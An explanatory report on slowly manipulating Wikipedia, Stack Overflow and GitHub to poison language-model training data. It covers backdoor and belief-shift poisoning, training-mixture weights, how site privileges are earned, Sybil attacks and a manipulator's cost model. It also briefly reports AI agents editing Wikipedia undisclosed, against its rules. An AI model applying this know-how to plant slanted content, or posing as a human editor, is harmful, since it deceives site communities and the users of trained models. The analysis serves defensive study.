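# Slow manipulation of Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and GitHub to influence AI training data

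## What slow manipulation of a trusted source is

Slow manipulation of a trusted source means joining a site that volunteers write and police, doing useful work there while hiding one's identity or aims, and later using the standing this earns to place slanted or harmful content that stays up. Wikipedia, the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and the code-hosting site GitHub are the obvious targets. Wikipedia's editors have worried for years about the effect on human readers. A newer worry is that such manipulation could also affect language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train them on text from these sites. Someone who quietly changed Wikipedia's account of a company or a war might also change a chatbot's answers about it a year later, and so reach people who never open Wikipedia.

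Whether this would work depends on several separate facts about websites and about models.

### How public text becomes a model

Developers begin with a corpus, the text that remains after they collect and filter their material. Much of it usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages with monthly releases. They add curated sources, which are sites they trust more than the open web because a community or an owner checks the content. For Wikipedia, they normally use a snapshot, a copy of the whole site at one moment, rather than the live pages.

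The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The model works through the corpus, predicting each next token (a word or part of a word). After these predictions, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The model learns facts through these adjustments, without anyone entering them by hand. If most sentences about an airline describe late flights, the model becomes likely to mention late flights when continuing a sentence about that airline.

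A freshly pretrained model only continues text, so it may well answer a question with another question. Later stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant or agent, mostly by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding the behaviour developers want. Post-training can also weaken things the model learned earlier. Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means looking up web pages while answering. Retrieval needs no training, so a changed page can reach a user the same day.

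Data poisoning is placing text in training data in order to change how the trained model behaves. An early blog post, vgel.me's *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, has a toy example. The blogger took 51,760 question-and-answer pairs, enough to turn the small model GPT-2 into a rather dim assistant, and mixed in 100 copies of one exchange recommending an invented app to a user who wanted to break into a neighbour's wifi. The resulting assistant recommended the app for wifi, for robbing a shop and for getting a flight to New York. Ten copies did not do it reliably. (This was poison in post-training, and in a dataset the blogger controlled, so it shows what poisoning is and says little about how hard it would be from outside.)

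Poisoning can aim at two different results. One is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The AI developer Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, planted one by adding documents to the training data that contained ordinary text, then a short trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The trained models wrote normally unless the prompt contained the trigger, in which case they produced gibberish.

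A belief shift is a change in a model's answers to ordinary questions about a subject, without any trigger. For *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues mixed small amounts of text favouring one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, into pretraining data. This clearly shifted the model towards giving a sentence that praised the favoured company a higher probability than the same sentence with the names swapped.

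A patient Wikipedia editor would naturally aim for the belief shift, because other editors would probably remove a block of gibberish within hours, while a sober, footnoted sentence with a slight bias might stay for years.

### Three conditions

An activity counts as slow manipulation only if it meets three conditions. First, the contributor hides something important: their identity, their purpose, or a link to other accounts. (A sockpuppet is an account presented as an independent person but run by someone who controls other accounts.) Second, the contributor builds trust by doing useful work. Third, they then use that trust to add content meant to last, or to change the rules that decide what lasts.

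The clearest description of slow manipulation comes from work on propaganda. *Information Warfare and Wikipedia* (Miller, Smith and colleagues, 2022) calls it entryism. It describes a hypothetical state that supports editors with no visible link to one another. These editors make many constructive edits, win the community's confidence and then gain office through its ordinary polls and discussions. From there they could argue about which sources count as reliable, or even about who counts as a sockpuppet. This would let an outsider change what the rules permit as well as what the articles say.

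Several better-known activities fall outside the definition. Vandals earn no trust, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports that editors revert vandalism within a few minutes on average. The paper also proposes an attack on Wikipedia in which someone makes a bad edit just before a snapshot. The edit only has to last those few minutes, so the attacker needs no reputation. Automated comment spam, which Graf and colleagues studied, relies on volume rather than reputation.

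Someone who sets up a new website doesn't need anyone's trust, because the owner decides what it publishes. The biggest known case is the Pravda network, a set of automated sites that repost pro-Russian material. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) estimates that the network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year, extrapolating from ten of its 97 sites.

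Manipulation of live search differs because it affects the pages a chatbot retrieves rather than the model itself. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, points out in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that a chatbot's operator can block a bad domain when the chatbot answers, but can't do the same for text the model has already been trained on. DFRLab calls full retraining the only fix. That seems too pessimistic, since Graf and colleagues found that ordinary post-training removed much, though not all, of the preference they had planted.

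### Hard cases

A paid editor who discloses the payment falls outside the definition because they hide nothing. Miller and colleagues report that Wikipedia's community grudgingly allows paid editing, but forbids it where it breaks other policies and, in some cases, where the editor does not disclose it. Disclosure lets other editors check the person's work more closely. It is less useful to a model, which normally gets the article text without any note on who paid for it.

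An advocacy group that adds only true, sourced facts is harder to classify. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) describes the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who made 125 edits across 115 pages, adding animal-welfare material to articles on fast-food chains and similar subjects. The edits follow Wikipedia's policies, and the paper, one of whose authors belongs to the group, says they are not adversarial. It also recommends Wikipedia editing to campaigners as a cheap way to influence models. Under the definition, the classification depends on whether the volunteers let other editors see that they are working together and why. If they do, the edits are open advocacy. If they hid it behind a record of unrelated good work, the edits would be slow manipulation even though they are accurate, because a careful selection of true facts can tilt an article as much as false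 ones can.

An honest editor can also drift into bias. Someone who spends ten years on articles about a national conflict may come to see one side's case more clearly than the other's, and write accordingly. This is ordinary bias, because the editor has no plan and hides nothing. But the articles may end up exactly as a manipulator would have left them, and an investigator with only the edit history may be unable to tell the difference. Miller and colleagues go further, arguing that the same behaviour can come from conviction, money or state direction, and that editors may not always know their own mix of motives. Wikipedia's working test, whether someone is "here to build an encyclopaedia", partly avoids this problem by looking at conduct, such as willingness to take feedback, but a patient manipulator would pass it for as long as they kept behaving well.

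The last case is an AI agent whose contributions are all sound. Wikipedia permits bots that their operators disclose and the community approves, as Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, notes in a report on OpenAI agents that tried to edit pages without following those rules. An approved bot that makes good edits is not manipulating Wikipedia. An undisclosed agent that poses as a person and makes good edits breaks the rules and meets the conditions on concealment and on earning trust, but it is not yet manipulation because it has not used that trust. It is also indistinguishable from the early years of manipulation, which makes it hard to write a detection rule.

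### The chain of premises

The claim that slow manipulation threatens AI models is really six claims in a row:

1. The source has weight. Developers include it and show its text to the model often enough to matter.
2. A concealed contributor can earn trust there, and trust makes other people check less.
3. Slanted content survives until someone takes a copy for training.
4. The text gets through extraction and filtering into the final corpus.
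5. The amount suffices to change how the pretrained model behaves.
6. The change outlasts post-training and shows up in the assistant that people use.

A long chain of steps is less likely to hold than it seems. If each of the six steps has an 80% chance of holding and they are independent, the whole chain has about a 26% chance. The steps are not really independent, though, and their dependence can raise or lower that figure. A mild, well-sourced sentence is more likely than a crude one to get past both human editors and quality filters, but it also influences the model less.

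The failures also differ in how much damage they do. If the source turned out to have little weight in training, poisoning through it would still be possible, but an attacker would have no reason to spend three years becoming a respected editor when comment spam reaches more of the corpus. This may be true of Wikipedia, which Graf and colleagues report makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. That figure doesn't settle how much weight Wikipedia has, because developers can repeat text from a trusted source during training, and because one article can be the main text a model is trained on about an obscure subject.

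The premise about trust could be wrong in two ways. Concealed accounts might be unable to earn trust, in which case the campaign would end early. Or trust might not help, because a newcomer's careful edit lasts as long as a veteran's, in which case manipulation would be possible but would not need to be slow.

Slow manipulation works only if the slanted content survives. If editors reliably found and removed it, an attacker would have to go back to timing edits against snapshots. There is some reason to doubt that they do. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism and has a stake in some of Wikipedia's most disputed articles, complains in *Damage Done* (2026) that the work of banned editors stays in place without review. Undoing an account's edits is a separate job from banning it, and much more tedious.

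The training claim is false if the text never enters the corpus, or enters in an amount too small to matter. Anthropic and its partners needed only 250 documents to plant a gibberish backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). That figure doesn't carry over to shifting a model's beliefs, because the backdoor used a rare phrase with nothing competing against it in the data. An attempt to shift a belief about Boeing with 250 documents would have to compete with a few hundred thousand ordinary documents about the company.

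If post-training removed the manipulation's effect, that would protect most users but not everyone, since some developers build directly on pretrained models. Graf and colleagues found that post-training removed a larger share of the effect in their larger models. This is encouraging, but their largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems.

Even if the last three premises were all false, a chatbot with retrieval could still look up the slanted article and repeat it. That would be harmful, but it is the same problem as a slanted article misleading human readers, and correcting the article would largely fix it.

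### Has anyone aimed at models?

People proposed poisoning models through public sites before there was good evidence that anyone had tried it. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and suggested that earlier research had skipped the question of how an attacker would get text into one. The vgel.me post argued more bluntly that anyone can plant data just by posting it in public, and predicted a new kind of spam written for models instead of people. Neither said much about manipulating a source slowly. Miller and colleagues had already described that approach, but they had human readers in mind.

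Some campaigns now aim to influence AI models, and the clearest example is a documented commercial contract. According to the Quincy Institute's *Israel is paying millions to train AI chatbots* (2026), the firm Clock Tower X built websites under a $46.5 million contract with the Israeli government, and its initial agreement called for content to deliver "GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Most of the sites get a few hundred visitors a month. The firm's head, Brad Parscale, confirmed the aim of influencing models to the Washington Examiner and said that public foreign-agent filings disclose the work.

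The Pravda network's aim has to be inferred. The American Sunlight Project said the network "may have been" built to flood language models, largely because the sites are unpleasant for humans to use and lack even a search function, but it also listed two other possible motives. A year later DFRLab called the intention almost certain. *LLMs grooming or data voids*, a peer-reviewed audit, is more sceptical about the results. Of 416 chatbot answers collected in April 2025, 5% repeated the false claims and 8% cited Pravda sites, nearly always on obscure points that reputable outlets had not covered. This is good evidence against panic over retrieval. It is weaker evidence about training, since the chatbots could search the web, and hardly any evidence about what the network's operators intended.

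Both campaigns work through websites their operators own. Nobody has yet documented concealed accounts that built trust on a curated source in order to change a model. The closest overlap is in DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), which counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. DFRLab took similarities between the language editions as a sign of coordination, but the count does not show who added the links. Many are in biographies and battle chronologies, where a volunteer looking for any source on a minor Russian officer could easily have added one.

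## How much weight Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and GitHub carry in training

Developers control a source's influence mostly by choosing how often to repeat it. A source's sampling weight is how often its text comes up in training relative to its size, and the easiest unit for it is the pass. At three passes the model trains on every page three times. At half a pass it trains on about half the text, once. The source's exposure, meaning its share of all the text in training, follows from that:

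exposure = (tokens in the source × number of passes) ÷ total training tokens

The figures are public for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit. According to its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the Dolma 3 pool holds 9.31 trillion tokens, of which Wikipedia and its textbook sibling Wikibooks supply 3.69 billion. The main phase of pretraining ran on 5.93 trillion tokens, including 2.51 billion from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. That is 0.68 passes and an exposure of 0.04%, or one token in about 2,400. (The 0.067% that Graf and colleagues report is a share of documents in the pool. The share of tokens is lower because encyclopaedia articles are shorter than the average document there.)

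So the model did not see about a third of this material in the main phase, contrary to the common belief that developers always repeat Wikipedia. Wikipedia's treatment was typical, since the pool as a whole averaged 0.64 passes. GitHub code got about three passes, and a set of mathematical web pages got four and a half. As a general rule, the report recommends saving small sources, even valuable ones, for a later phase, because they may make no difference among trillions of tokens. The institute avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times, and seven passes would have raised Wikipedia's share to only 0.44%.

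### Wikipedia's share since GPT-3

Wikipedia carried much more weight in the training of older models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on 300 billion tokens and took about 3% of them from Wikipedia, which meant going through the Wikipedia text 3.4 times. The Pile, an open corpus released at the end of that year, repeated Wikipedia three times. Meta's LLaMA (2023) drew 4.5% of its training text from Wikipedia, which was used about two and a half times. Another 4.5% came from GitHub and 2% from Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow.

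Training corpora have since grown up to ninetyfold, far faster than Wikipedia, so its share of them has fallen sharply. The number of passes over it has not always fallen too. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a German consortium's model trained on about 26.7 trillion tokens. The training mixtures assigned English Wikipedia five passes in the main phase and two in a later one. Adjusted for how much of each mixture the run used, the total is about 6.4 passes, nearly twice GPT-3's figure, and makes up roughly 0.25% of the training tokens. German Wikipedia got fewer than three passes.

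The later phase matters because developers now usually end pretraining with a shorter stretch on the text they consider best, while making progressively smaller adjustments to the weights. Text in this phase probably counts for more per token. *Olmo 3* cites earlier research suggesting that models memorise most strongly near the end of training, plausibly because little comes afterwards to overwrite what they learned. For *Nemotron-H* (2025), NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and found that it did 3.4% better with a phased order, which leaves high-quality sources such as Wikipedia for later, than with a random order.

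NVIDIA has since shortened the part of training that emphasizes sources like Wikipedia. It began 60% of the way through training in Nemotron-H and *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), and 94% of the way through in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).

Wikipedia's share of the training data stays small even late in training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes trial late-stage mixtures for Olmo 3's predecessor in which Wikipedia made up between 0.9% and 1.9% of the data, up from 0.1% in the main phase. Each trial used only 50 billion tokens, so a 1.9% share came to about a quarter of one pass through Wikipedia.

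Automated searches for a good training mixture can favour Wikipedia more strongly. They train many small models on different mixtures and use the models' test scores to predict which mixture is best. In *Olmix* (2026), these searches gave Wikipedia 1.2% to 1.8% of the mixture, compared with its natural share of 0.16%. Some popular tests, such as SQuAD, consist of questions about Wikipedia passages, so a high weight may partly reflect the choice of tests.

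| Model | Pretraining tokens | Passes over Wikipedia | Share of main phase | Share of late phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.3 trillion | 3.4 | 3% | no such phase |
| LLaMA | 1.4 trillion | 2.5 | 4.5% | no such phase |
| OLMo 2, from *2 OLMo 2 Furious* | 3.9 trillion | about 1 | 0.1% | 0.9–1.9% in trials |
| Olmo 3, from *Olmo 3* | 5.9 trillion | 0.7 | 0.04% | 3%, as questions written from Wikipedia |
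| Nemotron 3 Nano, from Droste and colleagues | 25 trillion | unknown | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Soofi S, from Droste and colleagues | 26.7 trillion | 6.4 (English) | 0.22% | 0.32% |

None of the recent models in the table is a leading one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the data mixtures behind their current models. Droste and colleagues complain that most open model releases also give little more than a total token count, and *OLMo* (2024) made much the same complaint two years earlier. The recent recipes that give the number of passes over Wikipedia differ by a factor of nine, so an outsider cannot estimate Wikipedia's weight in Claude or GPT-6 even to within an order of magnitude.

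### Rewritten copies

Counting only the original text understates Wikipedia's role, because developers increasingly have other models rewrite it. The late phase of Olmo 3's training included 3 billion tokens of reading-comprehension questions and answers that another model had written from Wikipedia passages, but no plain Wikipedia text. Those questions and answers made up 3% of the phase and contained more tokens than all the Wikipedia text in the main phase.

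*Nemotron 3 Nano* describes a simpler kind of rewriting. NVIDIA had a model revise English Wikipedia articles for clarity and formatting, after removing the references, notes and external links. The resulting training text contains Wikipedia's claims without the sources a human reader could check.

Of these datasets, SYNTH, which Soofi S also used, multiplies its source text the most. Its makers generated over 41 billion words from 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles, or about 700,000 words per article. Droste and colleagues put 120 billion tokens of the English part into their main mixture, more than twice what they gave all of English Wikipedia. A slanted sentence in one of those articles could therefore reach the model in many paraphrases if the slant survived rewriting. About two-thirds of planted claims did in Graf and colleagues' test of a different rewriting pipeline. However,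 the chosen articles make up less than 1% of Wikipedia, and SYNTH does not multiply edits to any of the others.

### Questions, answers and code

Stack Overflow's share of training data has fallen more than Wikipedia's. Neither Olmo 3 nor Soofi S lists Stack Exchange as a separate source, although general web crawls may include some of its pages. Other models still use it in small amounts. The late-phase pool for OLMo 2 included 1.26 billion tokens of filtered Stack Exchange questions and answers, which made up 0.5% to 0.7% of the trial mixtures that used them. *UltraBERT* (2026) gives Stack Exchange and Wikipedia 2.33 passes each, for 0.2% and 0.5% of the total, but UltraBERT is an encoder, a type of model that analyses text rather than holding conversations.

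GitHub has far more weight. Olmo 3's data pool contained 137 billion tokens of code from GitHub, and its main training phase used 409 billion, or 6.9% of that phase. Plain GitHub code made up another 10% of the late phase. Model developers also keep this material up to date. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists 173 billion tokens of new GitHub code collected through September 2025.

GitHub's share of Olmo 3's training data is about 160 times Wikipedia's, but it is spread over many more documents. The pool holds 167 million documents from GitHub and fewer than 7 million from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. A single file's influence depends on how many times the model trains on it, which is about four times as often for a code file as for a Wikipedia article. Models also learn much of GitHub's content indirectly. In the main mixture for Soofi S, about 2.1 trillion tokens came from public code repositories,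 and more than half of those were text that models had generated from the original code, including reviews, dialogues and translations into other programming languages.

### Filters, votes and stars

Curated sources also affect which other pages get into training, because developers have used them as examples of good writing. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes the usual method. Developers pick a reference set they regard as high quality and train a small classifier to recognise similar text. They then use it to score every crawled page and mostly keep those that resemble the reference set.

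GPT-3's filter worked this way. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt it from OpenAI's description, using 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books and a set of web pages as good examples, and 240 million words of random web-crawl text as bad ones. *AboutMe* (2024) lists several variants. LLaMA's developers favoured pages that resembled the ones Wikipedia cites. The developers of CCNet, an earlier web corpus, ranked pages by how well a model trained on Wikipedia could predict them.

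A slow manipulator would gain very little from such a filter. One altered article adds a few hundred words to hundreds of millions, and one extra citation adds a single example. The classifier in GPT-3's filter also relied on short runs of words, so it could not distinguish a false sentence in a sober tone from a true one.

Recent open training recipes have partly moved away from using Wikipedia as the standard for quality. Olmo 3's quality classifier was trained on Reddit explanations, chatbot conversations and instruction data. The OLMo 2 developers combined an earlier classifier of that kind with one trained on scores that Meta's Llama 3 70B had given to more than 400,000 web pages.

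Votes and stars offer a manipulator more influence, because they can determine whether each individual item is included. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the developers kept a Stack Exchange question only if it had an accepted answer and at least three votes, and kept the answer only if it had at least five votes. They also dropped code from GitHub repositories with fewer than two stars. *DataComp-LM* (2024) applied similar thresholds when choosing discussion threads as reference text, requiring at least three comments and a score of five or more for the best comment. An established contributor or someone with a few sockpuppets would easily meet such thresholds, while a newcomer's unnoticed answer would be excluded.

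There is little evidence that these signals make models better. *ScalingFilter* (2024) judges text by comparing how well a small model and a larger one predict it, and the paper varied the text that the two models were trained on. The data they selected produced average scores across seven tests that differed only slightly. The score was 51.12 when the two models were trained on Wikipedia, 50.30 when they were trained on unfiltered web crawl, and 51.27, the best result, when they were trained on WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

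The OLMo 2 trials compared whole mixtures, and the filtered Stack Exchange text always came with about twelve times as much instruction data, so the trials can't show how much the vote thresholds contributed. For code, the Olmo 3 developers found that selecting files by an educational-value score improved results on programming tests, but that score came from a classifier, not from GitHub stars. No published evidence suggests that a developer who stopped using votes and stars would end up with a much worse model.

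### Paid feeds

Wikipedia's licence already lets anyone reuse its text with attribution, so developers who pay for it are mainly buying speed and convenience. They buy it from Wikimedia Enterprise, the commercial service of the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia. In January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers alongside Google. The Wikipedia text used to train Soofi S, an open model, also came originally from Wikimedia Enterprise, through its snapshot service. Stack Overflow sells access to its questions and answers through a similar service, and announced agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024.

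These deals are good evidence that AI companies want the material, but weak evidence of how much weight it carries in training. The announcements don't include the number of training passes over the material, and a company may want the feed mostly for retrieval. For slow manipulation, a feed mainly shortens the delay between an edit and its use in training. Olmo 3 came out in late 2025 with a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, so more than two and a half years of edits could not enter through that copy. A customer with a current feed could train on edits from the previous month.

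### What a place on Wikipedia is worth

Measured by repetition alone, Wikipedia has little advantage over a good website. In the main training phase for Soofi S, the developers made five passes over Wikipedia and three over the best tier of web pages. For Olmo 3, however, the developers sorted web pages by topic and quality and allowed up to seven passes over the best, so an excellent blog post could get ten times the weight of a Wikipedia article.

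Text on Wikipedia has a good chance of entering the training data. *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (2022) notes that almost all Wikipedia datasets for training language models include every article, regardless of quality or subject. A sentence in the snapshot will probably reach the model. Even in Olmo 3's main phase, the chance is about two in three. Graf and colleagues estimate the chance for an automated comment on a random web page at about 0.13%. A spammer can compensate by posting many comments, but can't choose to appear in the main article on a particular subject.

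How much the growth of corpora protects models depends on the kind of attack. A new 100-word paragraph on Wikipedia, at 6.4 passes, would account for fewer than a thousand of Soofi S's 26.7 trillion training tokens. That tiny share may be little protection against a backdoor, since Anthropic's experiments suggest that success depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the corpus. Growth protects against a belief shift only where it adds text on the same subject, as it does for Boeing. A small-town politician or a minor chemical supplier may get almost no new coverage, and some of that coverage will be copied from Wikipedia. An edit to an article like that keeps most of its weight however large the corpus becomes.

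## What a contributor's reputation buys and what it costs to build

Anyone can edit the Wikipedia article on a small-town politician, usually without an account. A manipulator might still spend months becoming a respected editor first, because reputation brings formal rights and lighter scrutiny. The site's software lets some accounts do things it blocks for others, and people check a familiar contributor's work less carefully, or not at all.

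A contributor's formal rights are easy to look up, but the lighter scrutiny that comes with a good reputation is hard to measure. Experienced editors also tend to make better edits, so if their edits last longer than newcomers' edits, that doesn't show how much of the difference comes from trust.

### Rights on Wikipedia

Wikipedia grants its lowest rights automatically. According to its user access levels page, an account becomes "autoconfirmed" after four days and ten edits. It can then create articles and edit semi-protected pages, which are closed to new accounts, and it no longer gets some of the automatic warnings shown to newcomers. After 30 days and 500 edits, the account becomes "extended confirmed" and can edit more strongly protected pages. Articles on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict are the best-known of these. Wikipedia created this level mainly to enforce rulings of its Arbitration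 Committee, a panel of editors that settles the worst disputes. In April 2024, the English Wikipedia had about 2.38 million autoconfirmed accounts, most of them inactive, and about 70,000 extended confirmed ones.

People grant the higher rights. New articles normally wait in a queue for one of about 800 new page reviewers, but about 4,800 editors hold the "autopatrolled" right, which lets their articles skip the queue. The reviewing right could be even more useful to a manipulator with several accounts, since one account could approve another's articles.

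The 861 administrators have no extra say over what articles contain, but they can block accounts, lock pages and grant or remove most other rights. They can also read Wikipedia's private edit filters, and by convention they judge the outcome of discussions such as those about deleting an article. Between 2003 and 2024, candidates could become administrators only through a public discussion in which other editors examined their records in depth. Wikipedia's administrator elections page describes a second route, an election every five months. The May 2026 timetable allowed five days for discussion and seven for voting. According to Wikipedia's page for the July 2025 election, a candidate needed 70% support and at least 20 votes in favour to win.

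### Rights on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow gives each user a reputation score, which its parent network, Stack Exchange, calls "a rough measurement of how much the community trusts you". Users earn points mainly when others upvote their questions and answers. Meta Stack Exchange, the network's forum about itself, lists what the points unlock. At 2,000 points a user can edit anyone's post without review. At 3,000 they can vote to close or reopen questions and, with certain badges, run for moderator. At 10,000 they can see deleted posts and vote to delete closed questions, and at 20,000 they can vote to delete answers with negative scores.

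Stack Overflow users with fewer than 2,000 points can only suggest edits, which need approval. Each approved suggestion earns two points, up to a total of 1,000. A manipulator therefore can't reach 2,000 through suggested edits alone, and also has to write something that other programmers find useful.

Users can earn points in one subject or kind of work and use the resulting rights in another. Monica, a user of the rival site TopAnswers, contrasts this with a proposal at another rival, Codidact, to grant each right for a record of the relevant work. On Stack Overflow, someone who earned 10,000 points by answering spreadsheet questions can vote to delete closed questions about cryptography without ever having moderated anything. Wikipedia's automatic rights work the same way, since 500 edits about beetles also unlock editing of articles about a war. A patient manipulator can therefore earn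 trust on uncontroversial subjects and use it on contested ones.

Stack Overflow has recently made voting and commenting easier. Users once needed 15 points to vote a post up and 125 to vote one down, but Stack Overflow (2025) announced "free votes" for users below those levels. Stack Overflow's *Community Products roadmap update, November 2025* (2025) says the old thresholds had once been practical against spam and bad actors but now kept newcomers from contributing. The change could matter for training data if free votes count towards the scores developers see, because the OLMo 2 developers used vote counts to choose which answers to keep.

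### Rights on GitHub

GitHub has no site-wide reputation score, and each project decides whom to trust. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five roles: read, triage, write, maintain and admin. An outsider proposes a change through a pull request, and someone with at least the write role has to merge it. An admin decides who gets access and can merge changes without an approving review, even when the project's rules require one.

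Since 2021, GitHub has required a maintainer's approval before a project's automated tasks run on a first-time contributor's pull request (GitHub, 2021). This approval guards against abuse of those tasks and is separate from approving the code. By default, GitHub applied the requirement only to first-time contributors.

In 2026 GitHub began letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, according to its *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). Projects can also limit how many pull requests an outsider has open at once, and exempt people they trust. GitHub added these limits because the number of pull requests has grown while a person still takes about as long to review one, according to its *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and more than 90 million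 a month by mid-2026. GitHub plans to let projects exempt contributors automatically based on account age, organisation membership or an earlier merged pull request, all of which a patient manipulator would have.

A good record is becoming more valuable on GitHub, while Stack Overflow has made it less necessary for basic participation. But someone who only wants to influence AI models hardly needs a record on GitHub. They can put whatever they like in their own repository and hope that AI developers collect it. The OLMo 2 developers required a repository to have at least two stars. A good record matters much more to someone who wants to change software that other people already run.

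### Free accounts and the price of trust

All three sites let people open accounts for free. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur studied how free identities affect computer networks that protect themselves by giving the same job to several members. This protection fails if one member secretly runs many identities, which Douceur called a Sybil attack. He proved that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

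The proof covers networks that test each identity's resources, for example by making it solve a hard puzzle to show that it has its own computer. A member with ten times the minimum computing power could pass as ten members. Unless all the tests happen at the same moment, a member can take them one after another and pass as any number of members.

Wikipedia's thresholds are tests of this kind, but they require labour instead of computing power. One person can work on different accounts at different times, and with enough time can get several past 500 edits. The 30-day waits can run at the same time, which makes account age an especially weak test.

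The result doesn't show that Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and GitHub are defenceless, because each has a central operator that could certify identities but chooses not to. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but in practice someone has to check by hand or in person that nobody registers twice, which takes a lot of work on a large site. Even without certification, investigators may detect extra accounts by comparing the long public records they leave. Extra accounts are also less useful where people weigh arguments and sources rather than count votes, as Wikipedia's editors are supposed to do. Even perfect certification wouldn't stop a manipulator who uses one account and conceals only who pays them.

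Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how people can cooperate when anyone can abandon a bad name and come back with a new one. In their model, members of a large population repeatedly meet at random and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Nobody can tell an honest newcomer from a returning cheat. Cooperation can still survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members. A cheat who changes names has to go through that treatment again, which discourages cheating. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation, as long as people have finite lives and sometimes make mistakes.

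This helps explain why open sites treat newcomers with suspicion, and why that suspicion burdens honest newcomers, who owe the same dues. Stack Overflow made roughly this complaint about its old thresholds. The theorem doesn't show that dues will stop a manipulator. They work in the model because cheating brings a limited gain, but a government may value a slanted article far more than the months it takes to earn access. Dues on Wikipedia are also mostly useful work, and someone who enjoys editing may not find them a burden.

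Online marketplaces have a more direct version of the problem, in which a seller collects good ratings through many small, honest sales, then takes payment for expensive goods and disappears. A good reputation keeps a seller honest only while its future profits are worth more than one large fraud, so ratings restrain sellers who plan to stay in business better than those about to leave. Slow manipulators are a worse problem for a site because they value their reputation mainly as cover. They also don't need to disappear after the first betrayal, since readers usually don't notice that an article is slanted and so don't complain as a buyer would about a missing parcel.

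Raters can exploit a good record too, by judging many things fairly and lying about the one they care about. This gains them little in ordinary voting on Stack Overflow, where a veteran's upvote adds no more to a post's score than anyone else's. It is more worrying where one trusted person makes the decision, as when a Wikipedia administrator closes a discussion or a GitHub maintainer merges a change.

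### A simple cost model

The numbers here are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose each slanted edit has a probability h of exposing the account that made it, and that this probability stays the same from edit to edit. Then:

expected slanted edits before exposure = (1 − h) ÷ h

If h, the chance that a slanted edit exposes the account, is 5%, the account makes 19 slanted edits on average before the one that exposes it. At 1% the average is 99, and at 20% it is four. The actual number depends heavily on luck. At 5%, about half of such accounts would be caught by their fourteenth slanted edit.

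Next, add the honest work. Let C be the hours a manipulator spends earning trust and c the hours each slanted edit takes. On average the account makes 1/h slanted edits in total, including the one that exposes it. This gives:

hours per successful slanted edit = (C + c/h) ÷ ((1 − h)/h) = (C × h + c) ÷ (1 − h)

If an account makes 500 honest edits at ten minutes each, building its reputation takes about 83 hours. If each slanted edit then takes an hour and has a 5% chance (h) of getting the account caught, each success takes an average of about 5.4 hours, including the honest work. At $20 an hour, the honest edits would cost about $1,700, a negligible sum for a government like the one that signed the $46.5 million Clock Tower X contract.

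Money is therefore not much of an obstacle, but building a trusted account is only worthwhile if it works better than using throwaway ones. A manipulator could use a new account for every slanted edit and do no honest work. If editors remove 75% of these edits, each one that survives takes four hours of work, compared with 5.4 for the trusted account. Throwaway accounts take less time per surviving edit until editors remove about 82% of their edits. By this estimate, building trust makes sense mainly for pages that are locked to newcomers, pages that editors watch very closely, and positions such as administrator, and would make no sense in the case of the small-town politician.

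That conclusion depends on the honest work taking a lot of time. If AI agents cut that time to almost nothing, a trusted account would need about 1.05 hours per success, and building trust would be worthwhile wherever editors removed more than about 5% of newcomers' slanted edits.

The benefit of running several accounts depends on how often catching one exposes the others. Ten independent accounts would make 190 slanted edits on average instead of 19, for the same effort per edit. But the accounts share an operator, so catching one may lead investigators to the rest. If it always does, the ten accounts together still make only 19 slanted edits on average, because the first exposure stops all ten, and the operator has done ten times the honest work for no gain. The table gives the cases in between, still with h at 5%.

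| Chance that exposing one account exposes all ten | Expected slanted edits | Hours per successful edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 190 | 5.4 |
| 20% | 85 | 11 |
| 50% | 38 | 23 |
| 100% | 19 | 45 |

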